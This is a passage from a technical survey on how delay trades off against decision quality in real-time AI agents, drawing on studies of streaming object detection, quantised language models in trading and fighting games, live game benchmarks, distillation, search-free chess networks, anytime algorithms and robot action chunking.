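A good forecast, by contrast, makes a slower, more accurate function worth running. If the car can predict three quarters of the movement of the cyclist who rides at 8 m/s, only the remaining quarter counts as staleness error. The best time is then 100 ms and the error is 0.4 m, as for the slower cyclist.

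Error in real functions need not fall as a/t. Some functions stop improving after a certain amount of computation, and others improve in jumps. A best computation time still exists if more computation first reduces the total error and staleness eventually outweighs the gain.

### Streaming accuracy

*Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) measured this tradeoff for object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each object in an image. Researchers normally compare the boxes with the objects in that same image, however long the detector took. Because a car needs to know where objects are now, this benchmark compares the latest output the detector finished before the time tᵢ of each video frame with the true boxes yᵢ at tᵢ. *Streaming accuracy* is the usual accuracy measure applied to these pairs.

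The usual measure of a detector's accuracy is *average precision* (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the detector finds more objects, raises fewer false alarms and places its boxes more closely around the objects. Li and colleagues tested detectors on 24 videos of city streets, about 15,000 frames at 30 frames a second, using a single GTX 1080 Ti graphics processor. Their most accurate detector had an AP of 38.0 under normal scoring. It took 700 ms to process each image, during which 21 new frames arrived, and its streaming AP was 6.2.

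| Detector and image size | Time per image | Streaming AP | AP for large objects | AP for small objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Task Cascade, full size | 700.5 ms | 6.2 | 9.3 | 0.9 |
| Mask R-CNN, half size | 56.7 ms | 12.0 | 24.3 | 1.0 |
| RetinaNet, one-fifth size | 31.2 ms | 6.0 | 18.1 | 0.0 |

RetinaNet was fast enough to process every frame, but its input images were so small that it missed small objects entirely. Mask R-CNN scored twice as high even though it skipped frames. Engineers often require a detector to keep up with the camera, which here would have meant choosing the worst of the three detectors.

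Li and colleagues also found that a detector can score higher by sometimes waiting for the next frame. Mask R-CNN takes about 1.7 frame intervals per image, so if it starts on frame 0, it finishes at time 1.7. It can then start on frame 1 at once and finish at 3.4, or wait for frame 2 and finish at 3.7. Either way, the benchmark first uses the answer at frame 4, but waiting gives an answer based on a newer image. Choosing when to wait raised the streaming AP from 12.0 to 13.0.

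Forecasting brought a larger gain. A simple program linked the boxes from successive answers and extrapolated their movement, which took less than 2 ms and raised the score to 16.7. With forecasting, the best choice became a 93 ms version of Mask R-CNN on larger images, which scored 17.8. Forecasting also makes it worthwhile to compute for longer in the worked example.

Li and colleagues then simulated unlimited graphics processors, so that the system could start work on every frame, but the score rose only to 20.3. *Learning Runtime Decisions for Adaptive Real-Time Perception* (2021) reports a similar result for another detector without forecasting, which scored 13.9 on one processor and 15.7 on unlimited processors. Extra processors did not reduce latency, as in Riemer and colleagues' games.

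The best setting also depends on the processor. The best image height was 900 pixels on a GTX 1080 Ti but 600 on a P40. Using 900 pixels on the P40 lowered streaming AP from 20.4 to 18.2. *Learning Runtime Decisions for Adaptive Real-Time Perception* found that settings with higher AP under normal scoring often had lower streaming AP, so normal scoring does not identify the best setting.

Detectors soon became fast enough to remove much of this tradeoff. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used a detector that takes about 18 ms, while frames arrive every 33 ms. The benchmark doesn't use a result until the next frame, so making the detector faster would not raise its score. The remaining loss from delay comes from the boxes being one frame out of date. Training the detector to predict the next frame's boxes reduced this loss, raising streaming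 AP from 31.2 to 34.2 while adding less than 1 ms.

Even without this training, the newer detector scored far above the 20.3 that Li and colleagues reached with unlimited processors. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Yang and colleagues trained their detector on this collection of street videos, while Li and colleagues used existing detectors as they were. But it suggests that speed requires giving up less accuracy as researchers find functions that are both faster and more accurate.

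#### Driving with slower processors

A car also needs to know how far away objects are, and which system locates them better can depend on the processor. *Towards Latency-aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested systems that locate objects in three dimensions from six cameras. On an RTX 3090, BEVFormer scored 31.0 at 2.4 images a second, while BEVDet, a faster but less accurate system, scored 28.9 at 12.6 images a second. On a much slower GTX 1060, BEVFormer processed only 0.3 images a second and its score fell to 7.4, while BEVDet still scored 25.4.

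Peng and colleagues also built a system that predicts each object's path and corrects the positions once it knows how long the computation took. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles, it kept about 80% of its normal accuracy at 1.8 images a second. They compared several ways of dealing with the delay on this computer:

| Method | Streaming score |
|---|---|
| Keep the last answer until the next | 30.4 |
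| Assume each object keeps its speed and direction | 33.1 |
| Speed up the network to 3.4 images a second | 33.4 |
| Predict each object's path | 35.3 |

Predicting paths by assuming steady movement takes almost no computation, and it helped nearly as much as speeding up the network. The comparison doesn't include a faster network combined with path prediction.

### Trading and fighting

Delay is harmful in driving mainly because objects move, but in other tasks it is harmful because competitors act first. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested language models in two such tasks. The first replays one day of prices for Nvidia and Amazon shares. Every agent responds to each trading opportunity, and those that respond sooner get better prices. The second is the video game Street Fighter, in which two models control opposing characters.

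They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They also varied *precision*, the number of bits the processor uses for each number. Using fewer bits makes a network faster but its calculations rougher. Going from 16 to 8 bits usually changes the answers very little, but going to 4 can make them useless.

Their method, FPX, uses 4 bits only where this does the least damage. It runs each layer l of the network at 16 bits and again at 4 bits, and computes the relative difference between the outputs A:

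εₗ = ‖Aₗ(16 bits) − Aₗ(4 bits)‖ / ‖Aₗ(16 bits)‖.

The designer chooses what share of the layers to run at 4 bits. FPX runs the layers with the smallest εₗ at 4 bits and the rest at 8 bits. This lets the designer adjust speed in much smaller steps than switching between models would allow.

| Layers at 4 bits | Trading, 14 billion parameters | Street Fighter, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 801 ms, 23.14% daily yield | 222 ms, 72.5% of matches won |
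| 20% | 713 ms, 26.52% | 207 ms, 77.5% |
| 30% | not reported | 200 ms, 80.0% |
| 40% | 623 ms, 12.93% | 192 ms, 62.5% |
| 60% | 558 ms, 0% | 178 ms, 12.5% |

The opponent in these matches was the same 3-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, which takes 349 ms. In both tasks, performance first rose as the model got faster, then fell sharply as its decisions got worse. The best model size differed between the tasks. In trading, the 14-billion-parameter model earned the most even at 16 bits, when it took 1,302 ms. The 7-billion-parameter model took only 394 ms at 8 bits but lost 12.94%, because acting sooner doesn't help a trader whose decisions are bad.

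In Street Fighter, a model with 3 billion parameters did best. A model with 1.5 billion responded in 142 ms but played too badly to benefit from its speed. The game also accepts only about five actions a second, so reducing latency below 200 ms gives no further advantage.

Performance clearly collapses at high compression, but where it peaks is less certain. Each pair of models played 40 matches, so win rates of 72.5%, 77.5% and 80% mean 29, 31 and 32 wins, which could easily differ by chance. The trading results cover two shares on a single day, and Kang and colleagues report the best setting they found on the same tests. They also wrote the rule that turns delay into a worse price, and a different rule would change how much accuracy a trader should give up for speed.

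### The same games with the clock stopped and running

To measure capability and delay loss separately, a researcher has to test the same agent with the clock stopped and with it running. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with RealtimeBench, a set of 180 tasks in six games (separate from the Realtime-Bench mentioned earlier). Ten tasks per game serve as the final test. A program describes the current state of the game in text and lists the permitted actions, and the model chooses one. With the clock running, the game continues with the previous action until the model answers. Scores from 0 to 100 measure progress towards a fixed target in each game.

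In one recorded game of Snake, turning left was safe when the model received the description of the game. The snake moved every 667 ms, but the model took 824 ms to answer. By then the snake had moved one square down, and turning left led it into a deadly object.

Pan and colleagues compared GPT-6.1-sol, a language model that reasons before it answers, with the decision model Jev. GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds per response and Jev about half a second.

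| Game | GPT-6.1-sol, paused | GPT-6.1-sol, live | Jev, paused | Jev, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 48.20 | 6.20 | 29.31 | 21.78 |
| Snake | 42.71 | 0.12 | 39.65 | 14.98 |
| Tetris | 57.08 | 0.00 | 26.65 | 17.73 |
| Temple | 43.91 | 0.63 | 25.70 | 10.86 |
| River | 38.00 | 0.10 | 41.59 | 8.63 |
| Bird | 33.20 | 2.00 | 6.93 | 7.07 |
| Average | 43.9 | 1.51 | 28.3 | 13.51 |

GPT-6.1-sol did better than Jev in five of the six paused games, but Jev did better in all six live ones. On average, GPT-6.1-sol led by 15.5 points in capability but lost 42.3 points to delay, while Jev lost only 14.8. As a result, Jev won the live games by an average of 12 points.

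Delay did not lower Jev's score in Bird, where the player flaps to fly between pipes. Pan and colleagues suggest this is because the model chooses a schedule of flaps, which the game carries out until the next answer arrives. They did not test this explanation separately, and Jev's score in Bird was also low with the clock stopped.

#### Fast models that play badly

StartLux 27B, a decision model with 27 billion parameters, had the best live average of any model, but it scored only 16.62. It took 0.82 seconds to answer on average, longer than all but one of the other decision models. The fastest, JevK5 4B, took 0.25 seconds and scored 7.42. All ten decision models answered in under a second on average, but four scored below 5. Low latency is therefore necessary in these games, but far from enough for a high score.

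The best balance between speed and accuracy also differed between games. In Snake, StartLux 4B, a smaller model of the same family, scored 21.53, while StartLux 27B scored 2.35. The larger model's median latency was 0.86 seconds, longer than the 0.667 seconds between moves, and the smaller model's was 0.24 seconds. In Temple, where the player runs and dodges obstacles, the larger model scored 37.16 and the smaller one 2.04. Both models responded in well under half a second, so the larger one was fast enough to benefit from its better decisions.

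In Snake, by contrast, the slower of Cloudflare's two models scored higher. Clef took 0.58 seconds, just fast enough for one move, and scored 22.71, while Clef-flash took 0.30 seconds and scored 0.24. Once a model is fast enough for the game, better decisions can matter much more than extra speed.

#### How the clock affects the ranking

GPT-6.1-sol and Jev rank in opposite orders with the clock stopped and with it running live, so at some pace in between they would score the same. Pan and colleagues tested only clocks faster than the live one. Jev's average fell to 10.9 at 1.5 times the live speed and to 6.6 at twice the live speed. GPT-6.1-sol's average stayed at about 1.5 because the model was already too slow at the live speed. The designers chose the live speed. Temple, for example, runs at 30% to 70% of its original speed.

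Slowing the games further would eventually favour GPT-6.1-sol. Lowering its reasoning effort so that it answers sooner would also help, if its decisions stayed good enough. Pan and colleagues used medium reasoning effort throughout, so their results don't give the best live score the model could reach.

The text descriptions make the task easier than it would be for a robot, because they include the positions of objects and, in some games, an estimate of the time until a collision. An agent that had to work these out from images would need more time and make more mistakes. All the models received the same descriptions, so the comparison between them is fair in this respect, but their scores are weak evidence of how well an agent with a camera would do.

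Small differences between scores mean little because each game has only ten test tasks. Jev scored 17.73 in Tetris at the live speed and 19.92 when the game ran 1.5 times as fast, but the increase is more likely due to chance than to having less time.

### Late decisions and worse decisions

When a fast model does worse in a live game than a stronger agent, its designers need to know whether its decisions come too late or are simply worse. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, separate the two with an additional test. They trained a small network to play a shooting game by imitating a scripted teacher that knows the exact positions of the enemies. They then compared the share of shots that hit for three players:

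- the teacher without added delay, T₀
- the teacher made to wait as long as the network takes before each decision, S
- the network, D

The total gap splits into

a(T₀) − a(D) = [a(T₀) − a(S)] + [a(S) − a(D)],

where a is the share of shots that hit. The first bracket is the effect of delay on a player with the teacher's judgement. The second is the effect of replacing the teacher with the network while the delay stays the same.

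On a Windows computer, delay lowered performance by 6.5 to 8.7 percentage points, and the network's worse decisions lowered it by 6.3 to 8.6. On a Linux computer, delay had no effect, but worse decisions still lowered performance by 5.6 points. The network needs only about 2 ms per decision, and the game advances every 28.6 ms. Most of the loss from delay on the Windows computer therefore came from how it ran the game and the network together, so a faster network would hardly have helped.

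Researchers often convert latency into a whole number of game steps and repeat the previous action for that long, instead of letting the game run. A decision that takes 2 ms then counts as no delay. This method predicted almost no loss for the network, but in the running game the network's accuracy was 14.8 percentage points lower on the Windows computer.

A poor decision or a skipped step can also put the network in a situation that the teacher never encountered, so the training examples don't cover it. Shin and colleagues found that the network disagreed with the teacher in 22.7% of the situations it reached in its own games. Further training on such situations reduced this to 14.9%. A test that pauses the game while the network computes would miss some of these errors, because the network may then reach different situations.

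Their method requires a teacher that can play under the same delay, which is easy with a script but not with a person or a slow language model. RealtimeBench has no such control, so we can't tell from its live scores how much Jev would gain from answering sooner and how much from deciding better.

Shin and colleagues also simulated a conveyor belt on which a decision must arrive within 400 ms, before the part reaches the point where the machine can divert it. When they delayed both the teacher and the network beyond this limit, the difference between them disappeared, because neither could divert a part that had already passed.

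## Moving computation from use to training

A function that has to answer quickly can still draw on computation that took place before the agent started work. *Amortisation* means doing an expensive computation once, in training, so that each later use is cheap. The agent recovers the cost of preparation after

preparation time / time saved per decision

decisions. Suppose 23 hours of preparation, or 82,800 seconds, save 4 seconds on each decision. The agent recovers them after 20,700 decisions, which takes just under seven minutes at 50 decisions a second.

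For an agent with a deadline, this rule understates the benefit. A policy that takes 4 seconds can't issue a motor command every 20 ms, so preparation that makes it fast enough may be worthwhile even if the agent never recovers the 23 hours. The rule matters more when the slow function would have been usable. Under the rule, designers never recover the 23 hours if the task changes so often that they have to start again every 10,000 decisions.

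### Control laws computed in advance

Engineers have long used amortisation in *model predictive control*. At every step, the controller uses a model of the machine to find the sequence of commands for the next few steps that best meets its objective within the machine's limits. It carries out the first command and then starts again. In the *explicit* version, engineers solve this problem beforehand for all states at once.

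Suppose a cart stands x metres from its target, and a command u moves it by u metres, at most 1 metre either way. The controller looks one step ahead and minimises (x + u)² + u², the squared remaining distance plus a penalty for effort. The best command is −x/2 if the cart is within 2 metres of the target, and a full metre towards the target otherwise. A table of three regions, each with its own formula, can therefore replace the optimisation. Alberto Bemporad and colleagues showed in 2002 that such a table always exists if the model and the limits are linear and the objective is quadratic.

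The table can become very large. Each planned command can be at its upper limit, at its lower limit or in between, so a controller that plans one command for each of 10 steps has up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. With two commands per step, there are up to 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Many combinations never occur, but the table may still not fit in memory.

A neural network can take its place. Networks whose units output max(0, z) also follow a different linear formula in each region, and two such units reproduce the cart's control law exactly:

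u = 1 − max(0, x/2 + 1) + max(0, x/2 − 1).

Benjamin Karg and Sergio Lucia showed in 2020 that deep networks of this type can represent such control laws exactly, often with far less memory than the table. But training fits the network's parameters to solved examples, and the result usually only approximates the control law. The network may then issue a command that violates one of the machine's limits, so designers often add a quick check before the command reaches the motors.

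### Training a small network on a large one's outputs

*Distillation* trains a small network, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. If a recording shows that a pedestrian stopped, ordinary training uses only that outcome. A teacher might assign a 70% probability to stopping and 30% to crossing, and distillation trains the student to match both.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured when distillation is worthwhile for language models. Their networks had 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens. With enough data and computation, ordinary training did at least as well as distillation. The student's size limits its accuracy with either method, so even an excellent teacher can't remove the approximation error. Distillation used computation more efficiently only when the training budget was below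 a threshold that rises with the student's size and the teacher either already existed or had other uses.

Beyond a certain point, making the teacher more accurate made the student worse, because the teacher's predictions became too hard for the student to imitate. The teacher's size mattered only because it affected this accuracy.

Suppose a student model with 1 billion parameters learns from a teacher with 8 billion on 100 billion tokens. Training the student takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, and running the teacher on the same text takes 1.6 × 10²¹. Using the student instead of the teacher then saves 1.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, so the savings match the operations spent on training after about 160 billion tokens. If the teacher must be trained first, on 20 tokens per parameter, that adds 7.7 × 10²¹ operations. Designers who want ten students can spread this addition over all of them,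 but for a single student Busbridge and colleagues recommend ordinary training without a teacher.

### Chess without search

A chess engine may examine thousands of positions to choose one move, and a network can learn from the results. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish, the strongest engine at the time, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in the positions from 10 million online games. At 50 ms per move, the 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single processor 8,864 days. They trained transformers to predict these estimates. To play, the network predicts a value for each legal move and plays the move with the highest value, without examining any replies.

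Stockfish takes about 1.5 seconds to assess all the legal moves in a position. Even if the network chose moves instantly, it would have to choose about 510 million of them to save as much time as the labelling took. This is close to the 530 million positions in the training data because labelling each position required Stockfish to assess all its legal moves once.

Ruoss and colleagues held a tournament between their networks and several engines:

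| Player | Searches during play | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 s per position | yes | 2935 |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 search simulations | yes | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move (the teacher) | yes | 2711 |
| AlphaZero, 400 search simulations | yes | 2470 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network, 270 million parameters | no | 2299 |
| Leela's policy network alone | no | 2292 |
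| Ruoss and colleagues' network, 9 million parameters | no | 2025 |

The largest network is rated 412 rating points below its teacher, so it would score about 9% in games between them. It solved 95.4% of the test puzzles, compared with the teacher's 99.8%. Very few of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so the network had learned much more than a table of answers. With the number of parameters held fixed, adding layers improved the network only up to about 16 layers.

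In fast online games against people, the network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level on that site. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) advise caution about such labels. Online ratings run well above those from face-to-face play, and nobody has tested these networks in slow games.

Removing the search also doesn't make a program fast. The network has to assess about 30 legal moves in a typical position. It can do so in parallel, but Ruoss and colleagues still describe their models as too slow for computer chess tournaments.

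#### What followed

Leela's developers repeat the amortisation many times. As Sandmann and colleagues explain, Leela plays against itself using search, and its policy network then learns to predict the share of search visits each move received. If 300 of 400 visits went to one move, that move's target probability is 75%. The improved network guides the next round of search, which produces better targets.

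*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer design that added over 100 rating points to Leela with search, enough to turn an even match into a score of about 64%. Leela then beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a recent Leela policy network, playing without search, won all five games against a human rated above 2100. The strongest engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, on a scale that isn't comparable with the online one.

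Miłosz and colleagues argue that imitating a search is the wrong training for a network that will play without one. The search's visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that doesn't search. A sacrifice, for example, may win only if the player finds several precise moves afterwards. The training positions also come from games played with search, and the network reaches different positions when it plays alone. They therefore trained Leela's network further on games it played against itself without search, rewarding good results and penalising it for dropping moves it had originally rated highly.

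After about 2,000 training steps, the network's accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and on checkmates in four moves from 77% to 81%. Its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. A version trained only on puzzles solved more of them but lost about 260 rating points. The training did not help with any puzzle where the original network gave the solution a probability below about 5%. An agent may therefore still need to search when it acts to find moves that its earlier training had almost ruled out.

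### How much training replaces how much running

Andy Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much extra training reduces the computation a program needs during play. He trained programs like AlphaZero to play Hex on boards of up to 9 by 9 cells and varied how much they searched per move. With ten times as much training, a program needed about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well, down to a minimum of one evaluation per move.

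This exchange reduces total computation only if the program plays a lot. If training takes 1 unit of computation and all later play takes R units, the total is 1 + R. Ten times the training changes the total to 10 + R/15, which is lower only if R exceeds about 9.6. The exchange may still be worthwhile at a smaller R if the program has a strict time limit per move.

In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2023), Nikhil Sardana and colleagues added the computation needed to run a language model to the usual formulas for choosing its size. They concluded that developers who expect about a billion requests should train a smaller network on more text than would minimise training computation alone. They trained 47 networks and found that quality kept improving as the training text increased to 10,000 tokens per parameter.

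A formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models in 2022 gives a rough idea of the numbers. It predicts that these networks would be equally accurate:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training operations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.9 trillion | 4.3 × 10²² |
| 4 billion | 2.5 trillion | 6.1 × 10²² |
| 2 billion | 18 trillion | 2.2 × 10²³ |

Cutting the model from 8 to 4 billion parameters saves 8 billion operations per token, which offsets the extra training computation after about 2 trillion tokens of use. It also halves the time for each serial step, from 8 ms to 4 ms on the processor described earlier. Cutting it to 2 billion requires far more training text, and below about 1 billion the formula predicts that no amount of text would be enough, because the remaining error is approximation error.

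More training on one task can also make a network harder to adapt to another. Jacob Springer and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model with 1 billion parameters did worse after instruction training if it had first trained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) studied moving computation from training to use, by giving a small model more computation for each answer. The small model sometimes beat one 14 times as large, but on the hardest questions more training helped more.

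### A language model that writes the controller

The student can be an ordinary computer program instead of a neural network. In the *program distillation* of Zheng and colleagues, a language model writes a program that then controls the task without the language model. The language model receives a simple starting program, a list of the available measurements and actions, and the scoring rule. It repeatedly edits the program, tests it in the simulator and uses the results to revise it. The version that scores best on a set of development runs becomes the final program, which the researchers test on new runs.

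They used 27 standard tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, playing Pong and making simulated bodies walk. Scores run from 0 to 1 on each task:

| Method | Average score | Preparation | Time for all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs by Claude Opus 5 | 0.728 | 23.0 hours | 96 s |
| PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method | 0.656 | 5.1 hours | 147 s |
| SemIf-4B, a decision model | 0.239 | none | 264,960 s |

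The programs ran on an ordinary processor, and the other two methods ran on a graphics processor. Five of the ten language models wrote programs that beat PPO. The weakest model's programs scored 0.443, and the starting programs averaged 0.204.

Zheng and colleagues also had a language model, GLM-5.3, balance the pole directly, while the simulator waited for each decision. It got the highest possible score but took 9.4 hours to make 500 decisions, or about 68 seconds each, covering 10 seconds of simulated time. The same model took 38 hours to write programs for all 27 tasks, an average of 84 minutes per task. At that average, writing a program takes less time than direct control if balancing the pole requires more than about 75 decisions, or 1.5 seconds of simulated time.

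The programs' lead over PPO is less certain than their gain in speed. PPO trained small networks for at most a million steps per task, from a single random starting point, and researchers usually allow it far more steps on the hardest walking tasks. The programs led clearly on tasks with a short list of actions, by 0.864 to 0.733, but by only 0.633 to 0.603 on tasks with continuous actions, such as the force at each joint. The language models had probably also been trained on published solutions to these well-known tasks. On average, the first successful change to a program brought 68.7% of its total improvement, which suggests that the models often started with useful knowledge of the solution. That advantage is legitimate, but it may not extend to unfamiliar tasks.

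### Instructions written between games

A slow model can also help a fast one by giving it written advice. Pan and colleagues call their method TORSI (Two-Timescale Offline Recursive Self-Improvement). The fast student is the decision model Jev, and the slow teacher is GPT-6.1-sol, which was better in most paused games but too slow for live ones. Each round has four steps:

1. Jev plays ten practice tasks in a live game, while the system records its observations, actions and delays.
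2. The teacher studies the failures and tries other actions from saved moments, with the game paused or slowed.
3. It drafts instructions, Jev tries them in live play, and the teacher revises them.
4. Jev plays ten further tasks with the finished instructions, which replace the old ones only if the average score rises.

The instructions are short rules. In Mario, for example, Jev has to release the jump button before starting another jump, and in Snake it has to keep an escape route open. Jev's parameters don't change, and it never consults the teacher during a scored game. After two rounds, Jev had improved on the separate test tasks in all six games:

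| Game | Jev before, live | Jev after, live |
|---|---|---|
| Mario | 21.78 | 25.02 |
| Snake | 14.98 | 26.59 |
| Tetris | 17.73 | 27.77 |
| Temple | 10.86 | 24.90 |
| River | 8.63 | 24.87 |
| Bird | 7.07 | 16.00 |
| Average | 13.51 | 24.19 |

The instructions closed about a third of the gap between Jev's live average and the teacher's paused average of 43.9. Part of the remaining gap comes from delay, which better instructions can reduce but not remove.

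The practice steps appear to be essential. After one round, Jev averaged 19.35 with the full method. With instructions based only on recorded failures, it averaged 13.08, slightly below its original score. Practice by only the teacher or only the student brought little or no gain. The full method also involved more practice in total, which may explain some of its advantage. The final check was useful too, because it rejected the second round's instructions for Mario and Temple.

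Preparation cost $24.39 in fees. Jev costs about 1 cent per task and GPT-6.1-sol about 51 cents, so the savings from using Jev cover that sum after roughly 49 tasks. Jev also plays far better in live games.

The same instructions helped three other models on average. StartLux 4B's average score rose from 12.22 to 25.05, but mostly because of Temple, where its score rose from 2.04 to 64.51. Its average over the other five games rose only from 14.3 to 17.2. StartLux 27B improved overall, but its Tetris score fell from 33.12 to 24.08, so instructions that help one model can lower another's score.

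### New situations and changed tasks

Training helps only in situations that resemble those it covered. Most chess positions after the opening are new to Ruoss and colleagues' network, and it usually handles them well, but it has trouble finishing games that it has almost won. The training data gave every forced checkmate the same value, 100%, whether it took three moves or five. The network also has no record of its previous move, so it may switch between winning plans until it makes a mistake or the game ends in a draw. To compensate, the researchers added a little search during play. If the network's five best moves all have predicted values above 99% and Stockfish confirms this, Stockfish chooses among them.

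When the task changes, an agent that computes each decision afresh has an advantage. If a worn motor can move the cart only half a metre per step, a controller that optimises at every step needs only the new limit, while a precomputed controller needs a new table. A program produced by Zheng and colleagues' method stays fixed after training, so adapting it to a change it doesn't allow for would require calling the language model again. Pan and colleagues tested their instructions only in the games for which the teacher wrote them. Their method also needs a simulator or saved states to practise on, and a physical robot can't return to an earlier state, such as the moment before it dropped a cup.

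### Is the trade-off fundamental?

Zheng and colleagues claim to show theoretically that the trade-off between the quality of an action and the time it takes to compute "is not fundamental". Their argument rests on the earlier equation for capability and delay loss, but that equation doesn't show that a student can be both fast and as capable as the teacher.

Their experiments support the narrower claim that many standard control tasks have good, fast solutions. Allowing more running time can never lower the best achievable capability, because every function that meets a short time limit also meets a longer one. The trade-off therefore depends on when extra time stops helping. In the pole-balancing task, it stops helping almost immediately, because a suitable weighted sum of four measurements is enough to choose which way to push.

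Other tasks need more computation during use. The programs in these experiments read ready-made measurements and could not load trained parameters, so the experiments do not show that the method can replace a network that finds cups in camera images. Running the process five times and keeping the best programs increased preparation from 38 to 400 hours but raised GLM-5.3's score only from 0.718 to 0.746. In chess, even after training that drew on an enormous amount of search, 400 search simulations per move raised Leela's rating from 2292 to 2858 in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament. At that difference, the network without search can expect about 4% of the points against the version with search. If Allender and colleagues' assumption holds, no amount of training produces a fast policy that does well in their artificial worlds.

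## Varying the thinking time and acting while computing

In chess and some other tasks, an agent gives better answers when it computes longer, no matter how well it was trained. It can spend more time on the decisions that are worth it, and it can carry out earlier decisions while it works on the next one.

### Algorithms that can stop at any time

Many algorithms produce no answer until they finish. In 1988, Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term *anytime algorithm* for one that has an answer ready whenever it is interrupted and improves that answer the longer it runs. For example, a route planner can start with any route that reaches the goal and then look for shorter ones. A chess program can search one move ahead, then two, then three, and play the best move from the deepest search it has completed.

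Shlomo Zilberstein, who developed the theory in the 1990s, distinguished algorithms that can be stopped at any moment from *contract* algorithms, which must be given their time limit at the start and may have no useful answer before then. He and Stuart Russell showed how to make a contract algorithm interruptible. The agent runs it with a limit of 1 ms, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keeps the latest finished answer. If an interruption comes just before the 8 ms run ends, almost 15 ms have passed and the agent has the answer from the 4 ms run. In general, this method needs less than four times as long as a contract algorithm given the right limit at the start.

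### When further computation is worthwhile

In 1991, Russell and Eric Wefald gave the rule that an agent should keep computing as long as the expected improvement in its action exceeds the loss from the delay. A computation can improve the action only if its result might change which action the agent chooses.

Suppose a warehouse robot can take route A in 40 seconds. Route B takes 32 seconds if its aisle is clear and 56 if it is blocked. Both are equally likely, so B takes 44 seconds on average and the robot would choose A. The robot can find out whether the aisle is clear by analysing recent camera images. If it is clear, the robot takes B and saves 8 seconds. Otherwise it takes A. The expected saving is 4 seconds, so an analysis that takes 1 second is worth doing, but if it takes 5, the robot should set off on A at once. If B took 42 seconds even with a clear aisle, the analysis would be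 useless however fast it was, because the robot would choose A either way.

Estimating the value of a computation also takes time, so Russell and Wefald used quick estimates that consider one computation at a time. This can make the agent stop computing too early. Suppose route B has two aisles, each clear with a probability of 50%, and takes 32 seconds only if both are clear. Checking one aisle can't change the decision, because even if it is clear, B still takes 44 seconds on average. Checking both would save 8 seconds in a quarter of cases, or 2 seconds on average. Each check takes half a second, so making both is worthwhile, but a robot that values each check separately won't make either.

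### Networks that stop at an early layer

A neural network can work as an anytime algorithm if it has extra outputs partway through its layers. In 2016, Surat Teerapittayanon and colleagues built image classifiers that stop at the first output with high enough confidence in one label. In 2020, Wangchunshu Zhou and colleagues proposed stopping a language network once several outputs in a row match. Yang Yue and colleagues applied the idea in 2024 to a robot policy, which stops when successive outputs give nearly the same movement. In simulated tasks, this cut the computation in the policy's language model more than fivefold without reducing success.

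Suppose a network has 24 layers that take 2 ms each, with outputs after layers 8, 16 and 24. If 60% of inputs stop at the first output, 25% at the second and 15% at the last, the average latency is 24.8 ms, compared with 48 ms for the whole network. A robot arm with a control period of 20 ms would still get 40% of its answers late. It could use the layer 8 output for those inputs instead, but they are the ones on which that output is least reliable.

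The early outputs also need training. Leela's chess network, which was not trained to produce early outputs, played far worse when it stopped four layers early. Gao Huang and colleagues found in 2018 that adding early outputs to ordinary image networks can make the final output less accurate, because the early layers then have to produce answers as well as prepare information for later layers. They designed a different network layout to reduce this conflict.

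### Reaction time with action chunks

Robots that use large vision-language-action models usually spend the same computation on every decision, but they can carry out one chunk of actions while computing the next. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) reports a latency of 80 ms for a policy with 4.7 billion parameters on an RTX 4090. A robot taking 50 actions a second would carry out 4 actions in that time.

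Suppose the robot computes while it moves, and its policy starts processing a new image every 25 actions (500 ms). If someone knocks a cup just after the camera takes an image, the next image comes 500 ms later and the policy takes another 80 ms to process it, so the robot may not respond to the knock for 580 ms.

The worst case depends on the schedule. *VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calculates it from the latency L and the time D that the robot takes to carry out one chunk of actions. A robot that stops to compute may need D + 2L, or 660 ms in the example, because it has to finish the current computation, carry out the whole resulting chunk and compute again. If the robot keeps moving and its policy starts on a new image as soon as it finishes the last one, the worst case is 2L, or 160 ms.

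Stopping to compute also wastes time. *Same Path, Less Time* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of a robot that performs 20 actions a second and needs 150 ms per computation. After every eight actions, it stands still for the duration of three, which is 27% of the time. The pauses also change how the robot moves, so it may end up in situations that its training didn't cover.

The delay depends on where the policy runs. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) lists estimates for the robot policy π0 that range from 3 ms on a data-centre processor beside the robot to 273 ms on a slow cloud server reached over a 4G network. At 50 actions a second, 273 ms is more than 13 control periods.

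### Joining one chunk to the next

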